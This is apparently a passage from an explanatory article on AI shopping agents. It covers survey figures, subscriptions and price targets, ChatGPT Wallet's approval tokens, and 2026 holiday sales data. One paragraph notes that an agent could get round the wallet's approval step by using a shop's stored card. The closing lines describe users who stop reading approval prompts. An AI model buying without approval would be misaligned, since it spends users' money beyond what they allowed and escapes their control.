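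Salesforce sells AI agents to retailers and benefits if shopping with AI looks popular, so its low figure for buying is more believable than its high ones. It also reported that one in five shoppers now starts a search in an AI tool, and Schwartz described the main uses as research and finding deals. In December 2025, Forrester, which sells advice on this kind of shopping, asked US online adults whether they had used ChatGPT to search for products in the past month. The share who had was 35% in Generation Z, 32% among millennials, 23% in Generation X and in single digits among older people. Many people were therefore not yet asking an agent what to buy.

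People can also be more willing to allow an automatic purchase when they are asked about a particular one. In the most favourable cases that Shimizu and colleagues described, 41% of answers allowed it. The study had only fifteen participants, so that figure isn't a reliable alternative to a survey's 6% or 16%. But people who are asked a general question have to imagine the purchase themselves, and someone who pictures a non-refundable flight will probably answer differently from someone who pictures toothpaste.

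### Reorders and price targets

People already let software place some orders without asking them each time. With a coffee subscription, the customer chooses the product, the quantity and how often it arrives, and the shop keeps sending it until she changes or cancels the order.

Amazon also lets customers set a price at which it will buy a product for them. If a woman wants a particular pair of $250 headphones but would pay at most $180, she can set that price, and Amazon will order them if they drop to $180 or less. She already knows what she wants, and software can check the price far more often than she would.

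In both cases she has made nearly all the decisions before she hands over the purchase. Most of the remaining problems arise because her circumstances can change before an order is placed. She may have received a pair of headphones for her birthday by the time the price reaches $180, and the coffee keeps coming while she is on holiday. An expiry date on the instruction, or a message shortly before the order, would prevent many of these problems without making her choose again.

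Subscriptions and price targets are good evidence that people will sometimes let a purchase go through without approving it at the end, but much weaker evidence that they trust an AI agent's judgment. Neither needs a language model, since a calendar can trigger the coffee order and a price comparison can trigger the headphone purchase.

Instant Checkout was badly suited to these easy purchases because it let people buy only one item at a time, and someone restocking a kitchen usually needs several. When Walmart announced sales through Gemini in January 2026, it left fresh and frozen food out of the first version (Fortune, 2026). Cohen's comment about replenishment suggests that retailers also have less reason to welcome an agent for the purchases that need the fewest questions, because those purchases give them the least chance to sell the customer something else.

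Selling familiar products is not enough to bring in orders through AI agents either. Many of the groceries Instacart sells are weekly purchases, yet its spokesperson told Modern Retail in March that AI agents accounted for a very small percentage of its orders. Its ChatGPT app sends shoppers to Instacart's website to pay, which the company says lets it deal with stock, substitutions and dietary needs. Even a repeat order can require a new decision if the usual yoghurt is out of stock.

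### ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI returned to payments on 13 November 2026. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a way for OpenAI's agents to pay without seeing the user's card number. The wallet was first available only to US subscribers on the Pro plan, through OpenAI's always-on agents, called dots.

The user adds a card once and asks her dot to help her buy something. According to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*, she sees the items, the total and the chosen card before each purchase, then approves the purchase with a security check, such as a face or fingerprint scan. The card network then issues a payment token, which replaces her card details and has its own number and expiry date.

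An agent using the wallet can do more of the shopping than Instant Checkout did, but it still cannot pay through the wallet without the user's approval. This safeguard is also firmer than training Operator to ask first, because the network issues the token only after the user has approved the purchase. It protects the user only when the agent pays through the wallet. If a shop already has the user's card details, as Instacart had Fowler's, the agent could still use the shop's own order button to buy without approval.

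The table compares what the user decides under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | What the user approves | When |
|---|---|---|
| Instant Checkout | One item, the address and the payment | Before each purchase |
| Retailer's own checkout, reached from ChatGPT | The order in the retailer's shop | Before each purchase |
| Subscription | The product, quantity and interval | Once, at the start |
| Price-triggered purchase | The exact product and the highest price | Once, before the price falls |
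| ChatGPT Wallet | The items, the total and the card | Before each purchase |

The wallet avoids some of the problems that merchants had with Instant Checkout. Its tokens work in existing checkouts, so OpenAI does not have to build one for each shop, and shops can presumably calculate tax as usual. If people use the wallet heavily once it is widely available, the shortage of merchants will look like a more important cause of the earlier failure. If they still leave the chat to pay, a lack of trust or the wish to keep comparing options will look more important.

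ChatGPT still can't buy from many shops. Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Delta, Amazon and United ban purchases by outside agents. OpenAI warns that some websites may block the wallet unintentionally and that fraud checks may reject legitimate orders. OpenAI was not taking a cut of purchases at launch.

### The 2026 holiday season

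US shoppers spent a record $15.6 billion online on Cyber Monday, the Monday after Thanksgiving, according to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026). Visits to shops from AI tools rose 91% from the previous year, after rising 670% the year before, so there were nearly fifteen times as many as two years earlier. Adobe did not give their share of all visits.

Visitors who came from AI tools were also 72% more likely to buy than other visitors, compared with 17% in 2025, as Search Engine Journal's *Cyber Monday AI Visits Converted 72% Better Than Other Traffic* (2026) reported. But Adobe counts people who click a link in an AI tool to reach a shop, so its figures do not show how many purchases an agent made. Adobe also sells a product that helps brands monitor how they appear in AI answers, so it benefits if these visits are seen as important.

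Quantum Metric, another analytics company, found the opposite. In the five days before Cyber Monday, 3.01% of visits from AI tools ended in a purchase, compared with 3.82% of all visits to shops, according to etailment's *KI-Shopping* (2026). The two companies measured different days and used different comparison groups, so both results could be right. Quantum Metric also found that automated shopping agents produced far fewer orders than human shoppers.

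Shopify reported 6.6 times as many orders through AI channels over the Black Friday weekend as in 2025, and 5.8 times as many visits from AI tools. Orders per visit therefore rose by about 14%, and most of the increase in orders came from more visitors. Customers who come from ChatGPT now pay in the Shopify merchant's own shop, so a person probably confirmed many of these orders.

Meta's Muse seems to have placed the largest share of agent orders. Forter, a fraud-prevention company, attributed 53% of them to Muse, according to The Agile Brand Guide's *Yesterday's Marketing Technology & AI News* (2026). That percentage does not show how many orders agents placed. Perez reports in *ChatGPT's new Wallet lets AI agents shop and check out for you* that shopping had become a top activity for Muse's more than 10 million users, but that DoorDash and Uber had received few orders from agents. Muse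 asks for approval before it pays, so its orders are not evidence of autonomous buying.

OpenAI plans to let wallet users approve purchases in advance, within limits on the amount, the type of product or the time period. Visa had described similar controls in June in Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026), including limits on which shops an agent may use. Visa's Jack Forestell expects people to start approving purchases in advance gradually. In The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*, he imagines an agent asking "Do you want me to just not check?" after its user has approved a thousand purchases.

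By then she may have stopped reading the prompts. And if most of the thousand purchases were coffee and detergent, her approvals would be a poor reason to let the agent book her a hotel.
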